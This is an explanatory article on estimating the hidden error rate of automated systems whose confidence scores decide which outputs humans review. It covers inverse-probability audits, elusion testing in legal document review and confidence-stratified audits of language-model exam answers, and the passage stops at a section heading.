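# Estimating hidden failure rates when the model decides which outputs humans review

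## The problem and the basic calculation

The hidden failure rate of an automated system is the share of its unreviewed outputs that are wrong. When a model works in bulk, checking every output costs too much, so people commonly review only those with low confidence or a high risk score from a separate classifier. The rest go out unchecked. The rule that decides which outputs a human checks is called the review policy.

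Two government systems illustrate the scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes a scoring engine that graded 9,690,388 written answers from the state's school tests. Human readers rescored 28.2% of them, mostly answers on which the engine had low confidence, and the human scores replaced the engine's. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, a model turns employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes, and it assigns a code on its own whenever its confidence exceeds a preset threshold. It assigned about 92% of the codes this way for survey years 2021–22, and 81% for 2023.

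When people review the outputs that a score marks as doubtful, the reviewed outputs do not represent the rest. Reviewers do not see confident errors, which are wrong outputs that the score rated as low risk. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, note that audits weighted towards low-confidence outputs can underrepresent these errors.

Three quantities are easy to confuse because each can be loosely described as how often the system is wrong. The overall error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The hidden failure rate is the share of *unreviewed* outputs that are wrong. The missed share is the share of all *errors* that review fails to catch, which equals one minus recall (the share that review catches).

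### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs. It is uncertain about 1,000 of them, so people review all of those and find 300 errors. It is confident about the other 9,000, which nobody reviews, and 180 of those are wrong. For now, assume that reviewers always judge outputs correctly.

| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | all | 300 | 30% |
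| Confident | 9,000 | none | 180 (unseen) | 2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

The overall error rate is 4.8% and the hidden failure rate is 2%. Recall is 300 out of 480, or 62.5%, so the missed share is 37.5%. The same 180 errors sound tolerable when reported as a 2% hidden failure rate but not as a 37.5% missed share.

The company that runs the system sees only the first row of the table. Applying the 30% error rate of the reviewed outputs to all 10,000 would give 3,000 errors, more than six times the true number. This estimate is too high because the review policy selected those outputs for being doubtful. A better score makes the overestimate worse, because it puts more of the errors in the reviewed group.

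The other naive reading takes the 300 errors found as all the errors there are. The overall rate is then 3%, recall is 100% and the hidden failure rate is zero. This mistake is easier to make, because an output with no error recorded against it looks the same in a database whether or not anyone checked it. Taken by themselves, the 1,000 labels fit any number of hidden errors from none to 9,000, so the overall rate could lie anywhere between 3% and 93%. (Further assumptions can narrow such bounds, as they do in the cases from medicine and bail.)

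### A random audit of the confident outputs

Now the company draws 450 of the 9,000 confident outputs at random and has people check them. They find 9 errors. Each confident output had a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, so each audited output represents 20. Multiplying 9 errors by 20 gives an estimate of 180 hidden errors. Adding the 300 errors that reviewers had already found brings the estimated total to 480, or 4.8% of all outputs.

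The audit hit the true number exactly only because the example is tidy. Another draw might have turned up 6 errors or 13, for estimates of 120 or 260. The standard formula for the variance of a mean from a simple random sample, which Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, gives for a finite population, is

(1 − n/N) × S²/n

where n is the sample size, N the size of the group and S² the spread of the outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 2% error rate, S² is about 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The first factor is 0.95, because the audit has already covered a twentieth of the group. The variance is therefore about 0.0000414, its square root is 0.0064, and multiplying by 9,000 gives a standard error of 58 hidden errors. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 114 errors, so it runs from roughly 70 to 290.

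That range leaves recall much more uncertain than the overall error rate. The overall error rate lies between about 3.7% and 5.9%, which is precise enough for many purposes, but recall lies between about 51% and 82%, which gives little indication of whether the review policy works. Quadrupling the audit to 1,800 outputs would cut the margin from 114 errors to about 52.

The audit is an inefficient way to *catch* errors. It took 450 checks to find nine, whereas 450 checks of the uncertain outputs would find about 135. A manager who counts errors caught per hour of review will be inclined to cancel the audit, and will then have no way to tell how many errors get through.

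### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The rule "each audited output stands for 20" is a special case of a method from survey statistics. The Survey Statistician (2023) dates modern sampling theory to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who showed the benefits of drawing random samples separately within groups. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, supplied the estimator for samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others.

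Number the outputs k = 1 to N. Let yₖ be 1 if output k is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let πₖ be its inclusion probability, the chance, fixed before anyone knows the outcome, that a person checks it. Let Iₖ be 1 if a person does check it and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total number of errors is

T = Σ Iₖ yₖ / πₖ

with the sum running over all N outputs. Unchecked outputs drop out because Iₖ is zero, and each checked one counts as one divided by its inclusion probability. This is inverse-probability weighting. In the example the uncertain outputs have πₖ = 1 and the confident ones have πₖ = 1/20, so T = 300/1 + 9/(1/20) = 300 + 180 = 480.

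An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples that the procedure could have drawn equals the true value. Here the proof takes two lines, which the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* sets out in much the same form:

E[T] = Σ E[Iₖ] yₖ / πₖ

= Σ πₖ yₖ / πₖ = Σ yₖ

The first line holds because only Iₖ is random, whereas whether output k is wrong is fixed, even if unknown. The second line holds because the average of a zero-or-one variable is the probability that it equals one. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the confidence score, so the estimate would be right on average even if the score were pure noise.

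If the auditor selects each of the 9,000 confident outputs independently with 5% probability, the size of the audit varies around 450. Suppose 480 outputs are selected and 10 of them are wrong. Horvitz–Thompson estimates 10 × 20 = 200 hidden errors, which doesn't adjust for the larger sample. The Hájek estimator does, by dividing the weighted error count by the sum of the weights in the sample and multiplying by 9,000. This gives 9,000 × 10/480, or about 188. The two estimators agree when the audit size is fixed at 450. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on correcting measurement error with an audit sample, uses the Hájek estimator when audits favour uncertain units, accepting a slight bias in return for lower variance.

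Aronow and Samii show in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that an unbiased estimate of the variance also requires every pair of units to have some chance of appearing in the sample together. An auditor who takes every twentieth output from a random starting point gives each output the correct one-in-20 chance, but can never sample two neighbouring outputs together. The estimated total is still unbiased, but the usual Horvitz–Thompson variance estimate is too large on average, so the range around the total tends to be too wide.

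### How recall and the hidden failure rate are linked

Once the share of outputs under review is fixed, the three quantities are tied together. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study a pipeline in which a language model answers mathematics problems, a score ranks the answers, and the lowest-ranked go to review. They prove that

hidden failure rate = overall error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

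The proof is by counting errors. The total number of errors is the number of outputs times the overall error rate, and multiplying that by one minus recall gives the number that review misses. All the missed errors are among the unreviewed outputs, so dividing by the number of unreviewed outputs gives the error rate there, and the total number of outputs cancels. For the running example, 0.048 × 0.375 / 0.9 = 0.02, which is the 2% in the table.

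Gulati and Wunder used benchmark problems with answer keys, so they knew every error and could compare two scores directly. One was the model's own verdict on its answer, and the other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The model Gemma 3 12B got 6.1% of a set of school word problems (GSM8K) wrong. With 5% of answers under review, selecting them by the model's verdict put 26.3% of the errors under review, and selecting them by the probe put 48.7% under review. By the identity, the hidden failure rate was 4.7% with the verdict and 3.3% with the probe.

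Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of the harder MATH problems wrong. The probe raised recall only from 8.0% to 10.1%, yet the hidden failure rate dropped by 1.1 percentage points. That was nearly as much as for Gemma, though the gain in recall was less than a tenth as large. This is because a gain in recall lowers the hidden failure rate in proportion to the overall error rate. A recall of 10.1% was practically the maximum possible, since a review of one answer in 20 cannot hold more than about a tenth of the errors when half the answers are wrong. About 47% of the released answers were still wrong. Low recall can mean a poor score or a small review budget, and you can't tell which from recall alone.

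The identity can't replace an audit, because overall error rate and recall both depend on the number of hidden errors, and ordinary review gives only the product of the two. In the example, that product is 300 in 10,000, or 3%, which is consistent with a hidden failure rate of zero and 100% recall, but also with a hidden failure rate of 10% and 25% recall.

### Why a fixed threshold breaks positivity

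The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by each output's inclusion probability, πₖ, so every πₖ must be above zero, a condition called positivity. A review policy with a fixed confidence threshold violates positivity because it reviews every output below the threshold and none above it, which makes πₖ zero for all outputs above the threshold. This is true whether the threshold is an absolute score or a percentile.

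A better formula can't solve this problem. Suppose two companies have the same policy and the same 300 errors among their uncertain outputs, but one has no hidden errors and the other has 9,000. Their review records are identical, so any formula that uses only those records gives the same answer for both. Aronow and Samii make the general point that a design in which some unit has no chance of selection "precludes unbiased estimation of totals." Waiting for more data doesn't help either, because even after ten million outputs, a company with this policy has no labels from above the threshold. Raising the threshold provides labels for the band of outputs it newly covers, but still none for the outputs above that band.

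The solution is to give every confident output a small, known chance of being checked, as the audit of 450 does. In slides about its injury coding, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing. Texas takes the same precaution in its scoring by sending about 10% of answers, chosen at random, to human readers regardless of the engine's confidence.

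Even there, positivity does not hold for every answer. Before the random draw, the Texas engine automatically gives a zero to certain answers, such as essays of eight words or fewer and essays mostly copied from the test passage, and none of these go to human readers. On the third-grade essay, 9.6% of responses counted as too short and 5.4% as copied. The Texas Education Agency based these rules on evidence about the engine's performance and a judgement about which answers could not earn a point. The rules may well be sound, but if the copying rule wrongly gives a zero to a genuine essay, the random sample cannot find the error.

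A chance above zero is also only a minimum. Basu's elephants, an old joke among statisticians which Sheen (2024), in *Basu's elephants*, retells, has a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants from a single weighing. The circus statistician gives Sambo, an average-sized elephant, a 99% chance of selection and splits the remaining 1% among the other 49. Every elephant now has a positive chance, so the estimator is unbiased. But if the draw falls on the huge Jumbo, whose chance was one in 4,900, the formula multiplies Jumbo's weight by 4,900. (The statistician loses the job.)

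The same thing happens with audits that check too few outputs. Suppose the company gives each confident output a one in 1,000 chance of being checked, instead of one in 20. The audit will then find none of the 180 errors about five times in six, and the estimate will be zero. If it finds one, the estimate will be 1,000. The estimates average 180 over many repetitions, but a company that runs the audit once will get a number far from 180.

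### Inference from a design and inference from a model

The audit works because the company knows how it chose the 450 outputs. Statisticians call inference design-based when it relies on knowing how the sample was chosen. Model-based inference instead relies on assumptions about how the errors arise. Brus's chapter on soil sampling distinguishes the two by their source of randomness. In design-based inference, the population is fixed and the selection is random, whereas in model-based inference the sample is fixed and the randomness comes from a statistical model that could have generated many different populations.

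A model-based estimate for the running example might take the confidence scores at face value, which is a practice the exam-question studies test. If the scores imply that 1% of the 9,000 confident outputs are wrong, the estimate is 90 hidden errors, half the true number, and the review records would not reveal the mistake. A more careful analyst might fit a curve of error against confidence to the 1,000 reviewed outputs and extend it to higher scores, but this assumes the curve holds for outputs nobody has reviewed.

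A simulation by Brus shows that sampling some values more than others can bias predictions even with a respectable method. The simulation generates a map of values from a model with a mean of 10, samples it with a strong preference for places where the value is high, and fills in the rest by kriging, a standard technique for spatial prediction. The predictions were too high by 0.482 on average, even though kriging is unbiased under its model. "Unbiased" here means that the errors average to zero over all the maps the model could have produced. That doesn't prevent bias on a single map when the sampling favours certain values, as a review policy designed to find errors does deliberately.

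Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compare the two approaches on the success rates of AI agents. Their model-based method uses verdicts from three AI judges and no human labels, and assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the agent's actions and the true outcome. As they made the simulated judges' mistakes more alike, the method's average error grew from 0.0085 to 0.0343. An estimate that used a random human audit of 10% of the cases had an error between 0.0062 and 0.0096 throughout.

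That second estimate did use a model, but its guarantee still comes from the audit design. It starts from a prediction for every output and then corrects the total with the audit. The faulty prediction of 1% implies 90 hidden errors overall and 4.5 among the 450 audited outputs. The reviewers find 9, which is 4.5 more than predicted. Each audited output represents 20 outputs, so the correction is 90 and the final estimate is 180. A prediction that separates bad outputs from good ones narrows the range, and a useless one can widen it, but the estimate's long-run average stays the same. Ameur and colleagues require a minimum audit probability for every case, which is the positivity condition again, and recommend the randomised audit as the default whenever there is money for human labels.

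Brus favors design-based inference when validity matters most, and model-based inference when precision matters most and a reasonably good statistical model is available. The case for design-based inference seems strong for hidden errors, because the available statistical model usually relies on the same score whose failures are in question.

Little (2022), however, argues in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* that the design-based approach accounts for too little of what goes wrong in practice. The usual symmetric range, like the one computed above, performs very badly in small samples when the true rate is near zero, which is where a hidden failure rate should be. Lawyers who sample discarded documents constantly face this problem. Little also points out that handling missing or wrong answers requires a model, whatever the sampling design.

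Reviewers' wrong answers are the more serious worry, and the example assumed there were none. If reviewers miss a quarter of the errors they see, the audit's estimate will average 135 hidden errors instead of 180. False alarms do more damage because far more outputs are correct than wrong. In an audit of 450 outputs with 9 real errors, reviewers who wrongly reject 1% of the 441 correct outputs add about 4.4 false errors to the count. After weighting, these add about 88 to the estimate of hidden errors.

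## Document review in lawsuits: a random sample of what was set aside

In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. The other side must then search its files and hand over whatever is "responsive", meaning relevant to the demand. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that one person reading about 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million.

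Lawyers therefore use software to choose what they read, a practice called technology-assisted review. In a common version, a model ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and lawyers read the top batch. The model learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again, and this repeats until the batches contain few relevant documents. O'Halloran and colleagues' reviewers stopped once fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200. Nobody reads the remainder, which lawyers call the null set or discard pile. A confident error here is a relevant document that the software ranked too low for anyone to open.

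In an elusion test, lawyers read a simple random sample of the documents that were set aside. The elusion rate is the share of all the set-aside documents that are relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes it as "precision in the unreviewed documents." This is the hidden failure rate for document review, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the review found.

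### Why a low elusion rate can hide low recall

Suppose a search finds 20,000 relevant documents and sets aside 1,000,000.

| Elusion rate | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 80% |
| 1.0% | 10,000 | 67% |

At an elusion rate of 1.0%, the search has missed a third of the relevant documents. The number of relevant documents found matters as much as the rate. If the search had found only 2,000, an elusion rate of 0.5% would mean a recall of 29%. If only 0.5% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing still has an elusion rate of 0.5%. The law firm Hunton makes the same point in *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, saying that a rate that is reassuring in one case can be worrying in another where relevant documents are rarer.

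### The arithmetic of rare errors

Early elusion tests often used 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the elusion rate with 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the result "an odd fixation on the number 2399." That margin is the worst case, which occurs when half the pile is relevant, and it is too wide to be useful for a rate near 0.5%. In the example, an elusion rate of 2.5% would mean a recall of 44%.

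The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, does better. If a sample of n documents contains x relevant ones, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to x

If the true rate of relevant documents were at the upper end of the interval, a sample would contain x or fewer of them only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, a sample would contain x or more 2.5% of the time. For 12 relevant documents in a sample of 2,399, the interval runs from 0.26% to 0.87%. That puts recall in the example between about 70% and 89%, which is still a wide range.

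The exact interval matters most when the sample contains very few relevant documents. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which 3 of 1,078 sampled set-aside documents are relevant. The exact interval is 0.06% to 0.81%, whereas the usual symmetric interval would start below zero. With 4,000 relevant documents found and about 100,000 documents set aside, recall is between 83% and 99%, which the article considers adequate to defend in court. It estimates that measuring recall to within 5 points would have required sampling around 5,000 documents from the whole collection, because few of them would be relevant.

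If the sample contains no relevant documents, the formula becomes simple. The chance of drawing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: no errors in 300 draws still allows a rate of about 1%. (It puts the whole 5% risk on the upper side. The two-sided interval above allows 2.5% there, which gives 3.7/n, or about 1.2%.)

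The same reasoning gives the sample needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a rate is below some limit.

| Limit | No errors found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

Even these numbers can be too low, because a good system can fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error 78% of the time, and the auditor will then need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

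Auditors can safely draw more documents only if they plan for it. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which lawyers who fail an elusion test add the sample to the model's training data, resume the review and test again until they pass. This biases the result, since the process tends to stop when a lucky sample makes the search look better than it is. With a true elusion rate of 0.5%, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no relevant documents. If the extra review between tests barely changes that rate, the chance that at least one of five fresh samples contains none is 72%.

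Lewis and colleagues calculate that to show a recall of 80% with 95% confidence, a random sample must contain at least 14 relevant documents, and the search must have found all of them. One of their test categories had about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one, so a random sample would need nearly 5,800 documents to include 14 relevant ones.

### A court-ordered protocol

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a fuller test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case about chicken prices. Once a party believes that its search is substantially complete, it must do the following:

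1. Divide the collection into documents that the review found responsive, documents that a person read and rejected, and documents that the software excluded from reading.
2. Draw 500 documents at random from the responsive group, 500 from the rejected group and 2,000 from the excluded group.
3. Mix all 3,000 together, with no indication of where each came from or how anyone coded it.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the case read and code them.
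5. Multiply the size of each group by the share of its sample that the lawyer marked responsive. This estimates the relevant documents found, wrongly rejected and never read. Recall is the first number divided by the sum of all three.
6. Give the other side the results, along with any responsive documents that the review had missed and that are not legally privileged.

The calculation again uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, with a different inclusion probability for each group. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but recall alone isn't decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. If they can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides.

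The groups in the middle of this calculation can greatly change the answer. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest gives a hypothetical case with 5,000,000 documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as responsive and reject 750,000, and nobody reads the other 4,000,000. An elusion sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which implies that 80,000 of the 4,000,000 are relevant and were missed. If all 250,000 documents marked responsive are counted as correct, recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

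The other two samples lower the recall estimate. The expert confirms 450 of the 500 documents that reviewers marked responsive, so the number found falls to 225,000. The expert also finds 200 relevant documents among the 500 that reviewers rejected, which implies another 300,000 missed. Recall is now 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had read and rejected most of the missed documents, and an elusion test can't detect those because it samples only the unread pile.

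The court's protocol starts from the collection that remains after keyword searches and other filters, and it assumes that this collection is complete. Forrest points out that if keywords keep only half the relevant documents and the later review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%.

### What language-model tools report

Some newer tools, such as aiR for Review from the e-discovery company Relativity, use a language model to classify every document according to written instructions. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* explains that reviewers code a sample from the whole document set, and the software compares their decisions with the model's. The software then reports elusion, recall, precision and the share of documents that are relevant, each with an exact 95% interval.

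These intervals account for sampling error but not reviewers' mistakes, since the software treats human coding as correct. The recall formula also leaves out documents the model could not process, which are counted in a separate error rate. Users can change the score cutoff after seeing the results. If they choose the cutoff that looks best on that sample, its interval will probably be too optimistic, for much the same reason as with repeated elusion tests.

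A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's aiR for Review, which uses a language model, with a team of 24 reviewers using the company's older ranking software. Both reviewed about 45,000 documents from an opioid company's public archive. An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 without seeing either result and marked 73 as responsive. Redgrave's Robert Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's own blog, that recall was 88% for the language model and 64% for the team. The elusion rates look much closer, at 1% and 3%. Because the sample had 73 responsive documents, the exact confidence intervals for recall are wide, roughly 78% to 94% for the model and 52% to 75% for the team.

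The team's own elusion test had estimated recall at 100% because its sample of the software's discards contained no relevant documents. The sample result was accurate but applied only to those discards. The study attributes the difference to relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. Those rejections also became training examples for the software.

### The dispute over elusion tests

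O'Halloran and colleagues argue that lawyers should stop using elusion tests as validation. Their evidence comes from an Irish lawsuit over an insurance company's failure, in which barristers used a commercial tool to search 169,000 documents for several topics. They estimated the tool's recall from an elusion test read by the original reviewers, from the same sample read by an independent reviewer, and from a blind sample that also covered documents people had read.

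| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reviewer | Blind sample of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The ordinary elusion test gave a higher figure than the blind sample on five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 points, and a lower figure on topic 4. Two of the study's five contributors, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, developed the rival tool that did better in the trial, and Grossman was the special master who signed the Broiler Chicken protocol. Still, the Redgrave result is in the same direction and comes from a different group.

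Courts have moved towards the fuller test, though not uniformly. In a 2025 case over insulin prices, Express Scripts proposed an elusion set that left out documents that had gone through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports the judge's concern that this could make recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable." The judge ordered the Broiler Chicken method, but called the record limited and was somewhat reluctant to impose one side's metrics on the other. Forrest, who advised plaintiffs in that case, notes a similar ruling against Uber. By contrast, a federal judge in 2018 ordered an elusion test for a keyword search and found the burden proportionate, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*.

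The disagreement is partly about what the test includes. Another special master described elusion testing as standard quality assurance, but the law firm Sidley quotes a definition in which the null set also contains documents that reviewers read and rejected. A sample from this larger set can catch responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected, but it doesn't check the documents marked responsive.

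Herbert Roitblat, a long-standing defender of elusion, argues in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) that elusion and recall are so closely related that knowing one reveals much about the other. He proposes a pass-or-fail check in which reviewers set a maximum elusion rate, calculate the sample size, and accept the search if the sample contains nothing relevant. This is sound for one planned test of what the software discarded, but the critics seem right that it doesn't support a claim about the recall of the whole search. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods, even though three of its five contributors work at Relativity.

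### When the reviewer knows the software's verdict

People who review an elusion sample often know that it comes from the discard pile and that they aren't expected to find anything relevant. O'Halloran and colleagues argue that this makes reviewers overlook relevant documents, which inflates estimated recall. The Broiler Chicken protocol mixes in documents that the search had found, so reviewers no longer have this cue. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) treats independent relevance judgements as a condition for any valid recall estimate.

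The Irish figures only partly support the claim about bias. If the original reviewers were simply overlooking relevant documents, an independent reader of the same sample should have lowered recall on most topics. Among the ten topics with both readings reported, recall fell on three, rose on six and stayed the same on one. On another topic, missing from the table because it had no blind estimate, recall fell from 89% to 15%. The comparison shows more clearly that changing the reader can move the estimate by far more than the sampling margin.

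The Redgrave study also tested what happens when an expert sees the language model's explanations. After the blind reading, the expert used them to re-examine 151 documents that he had rejected and the model had marked responsive. He changed 10 to responsive. Keeling presents this as a case of the model helping an expert find documents he had missed. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, replies that nobody checked whether the explanations were right or merely persuasive, and that the expert never reconsidered documents he had marked responsive.

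The choice of documents meant that changes of mind could raise the model's recall but not lower it. If the 10 changes count as correct, recall rises from 64 out of 73 to 74 out of 83. A fairer check would include documents that the model rejected and have a second expert judge the disputed ones without seeing the explanations.

### When errors share a cause

Missed documents often have something in common, such as a code name that the model never learned. The exact interval is still valid if the auditor draws individual documents at random from the whole pile, because each draw has the same chance of being relevant no matter how the relevant documents are related.

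If errors tend to occur together within email threads, sampling whole threads provides less evidence than sampling the same number of messages independently. Suppose the auditor draws 30 threads of 10 messages each and finds no errors. If errors always affect a whole thread, the 300 messages provide only as much evidence as 30 independent draws, and the upper bound on the error rate from the rule of three is about 10% instead of 1%. In general, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of documents per thread and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same thread.

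Shared causes also affect how much harm a given rate can do. If all 100 documents about one secret meeting are in a discard pile of 1,000,000, the search has missed the whole subject, but the elusion rate could still be very low. A random sample of 2,399 documents from the pile has only a 21% chance of including any of the 100.

*FOMO* (Roitblat, 2021) argues that courts should ask how likely the missed documents are to contain significant new information, since the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. This supports accepting an imperfect search if the missed documents mostly repeat what it found. High recall alone doesn't show that they do, because software that looks for documents similar to known relevant ones is most likely to miss unfamiliar ones. Reading the missed documents in a sample, and searching for others like them, is more informative than the rate by itself.

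## Language models on exam questions: audits stratified by stated confidence

An elusion test samples from all the unread documents as a single group. A language model can output a probability that each of its answers is correct, and taking these probabilities at face value gives an estimate of the error rate without any human labels. Alternatively, auditors can use the probabilities only to sort the answers into groups, then check a random sample from each group instead of sampling from all the answers together.

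Choi and colleagues tested both uses on exam questions. They ran ten models on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and eight models on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which adds images. On MMLU-Pro each model had to pick an option, justify it in at most 30 words and give the probability, from 1 to 100, that it was right. To simulate an audit, they used the answer keys in place of human reviewers, revealing the key for a sample of questions, and then compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy.

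### Taking stated confidence at face value

A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. If Cᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, a calibrated model's expected number of errors in any group of answers is

Σ (1 − Cᵢ)

and dividing by the size of the group gives its error rate. In the running example, an average confidence of 98% across the 9,000 unreviewed outputs would imply 180 errors. That is what the audit of 450 found, but here it costs nothing. The method also works for groups too small to sample, and it doesn't need perfect calibration. Overconfidence on some answers does no harm if underconfidence on others in the same group cancels it.

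On the exam questions, the errors in stated confidence did not cancel out. Answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and all eight were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro. The widest gap between average confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Since the least accurate of the eight models got 27.2% of the questions right, the model with that gap must have had an average confidence of at least 86.8%. Anyone relying on that confidence would have expected at most 13.2% of its answers to be wrong, but at least 59.6% were.

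Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model, but its gap between confidence and accuracy on MMMU-Pro was still 10.1 points. Its expected calibration error was 0.108, or 10.8 points. This is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others would cancel in the overall gap but not in the calibration error. Because the two figures are almost equal, Sonnet 5 must have been overconfident across nearly its whole range.

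Fitting a correction curve still requires a random audit, because the labelled answers have to include confident ones. The gap also varies so much between models and tests that a correction fitted to one may not suit another.

### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

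Rates differ greatly among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates leave correct answers out of the denominator, so they are not hidden failure rates. If people handle the questions a model declines and nobody checks the rest, the hidden failure rate is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and answered 11% of the other 42% wrongly. That is about 5% of all questions, so about 7% of its answers were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.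 Those figures imply about 65% right and 17% wrong, so about 21% of its answers were wrong. Both calculations ignore partial answers. Claude Opus 5.5's hidden failure rate would be about three times as high as Gemini 4 Carbon's, even though it answered more questions correctly.

The rate can also change abruptly when a company replaces a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An audit of one release may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the next.

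### Using confidence only to sort the answers

Stated confidence can also be used to stratify an audit, which avoids the calibration problem. Choi and colleagues divided the answers into five 20-point bands of stated confidence and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. Strata can instead be based on other signals, such as semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

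Let band j contain Nⱼ of the N answers, so that its weight is Wⱼ = Nⱼ/N. Draw nⱼ answers from it at random and let êⱼ be the share of those that are wrong. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is

ê = Σ Wⱼ êⱼ

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate with an inclusion probability of nⱼ/Nⱼ for every answer in band j, so it is unbiased. The weights are known exactly, because every answer has a stated confidence whether or not anyone checks it.

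This formula uses stated confidence only to assign each answer to a band. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 60% of the time, reviewers will find that 40% of the sampled answers in that band are wrong, and the estimate will use that 40%. Halving every confidence score and every boundary between bands would leave the estimate unchanged.

The variance follows from the formula for a simple random sample. The samples from different bands are independent, so their variances add, and each is multiplied by the square of its weight:

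Var(ê) = Σ Wⱼ² (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) Sⱼ²/nⱼ

For right-or-wrong outcomes, Sⱼ² is approximately eⱼ(1 − eⱼ), where eⱼ is the band's true error rate.

Stratifying helps when the bands have different error rates. The spread of outcomes across all the answers splits into two parts:

S² ≈ Σ Wⱼ Sⱼ² + Σ Wⱼ (eⱼ − e)²

The first part is the spread within bands and the second is the spread between them. Both affect a simple random sample, which may by chance include too many answers from a band with a high error rate. When each band's share of the sample matches its share of the answers, only the spread within bands remains. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, all the bands would have about the same error rate, and stratifying would gain nothing but do almost no harm.

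### Dividing the labels among the bands

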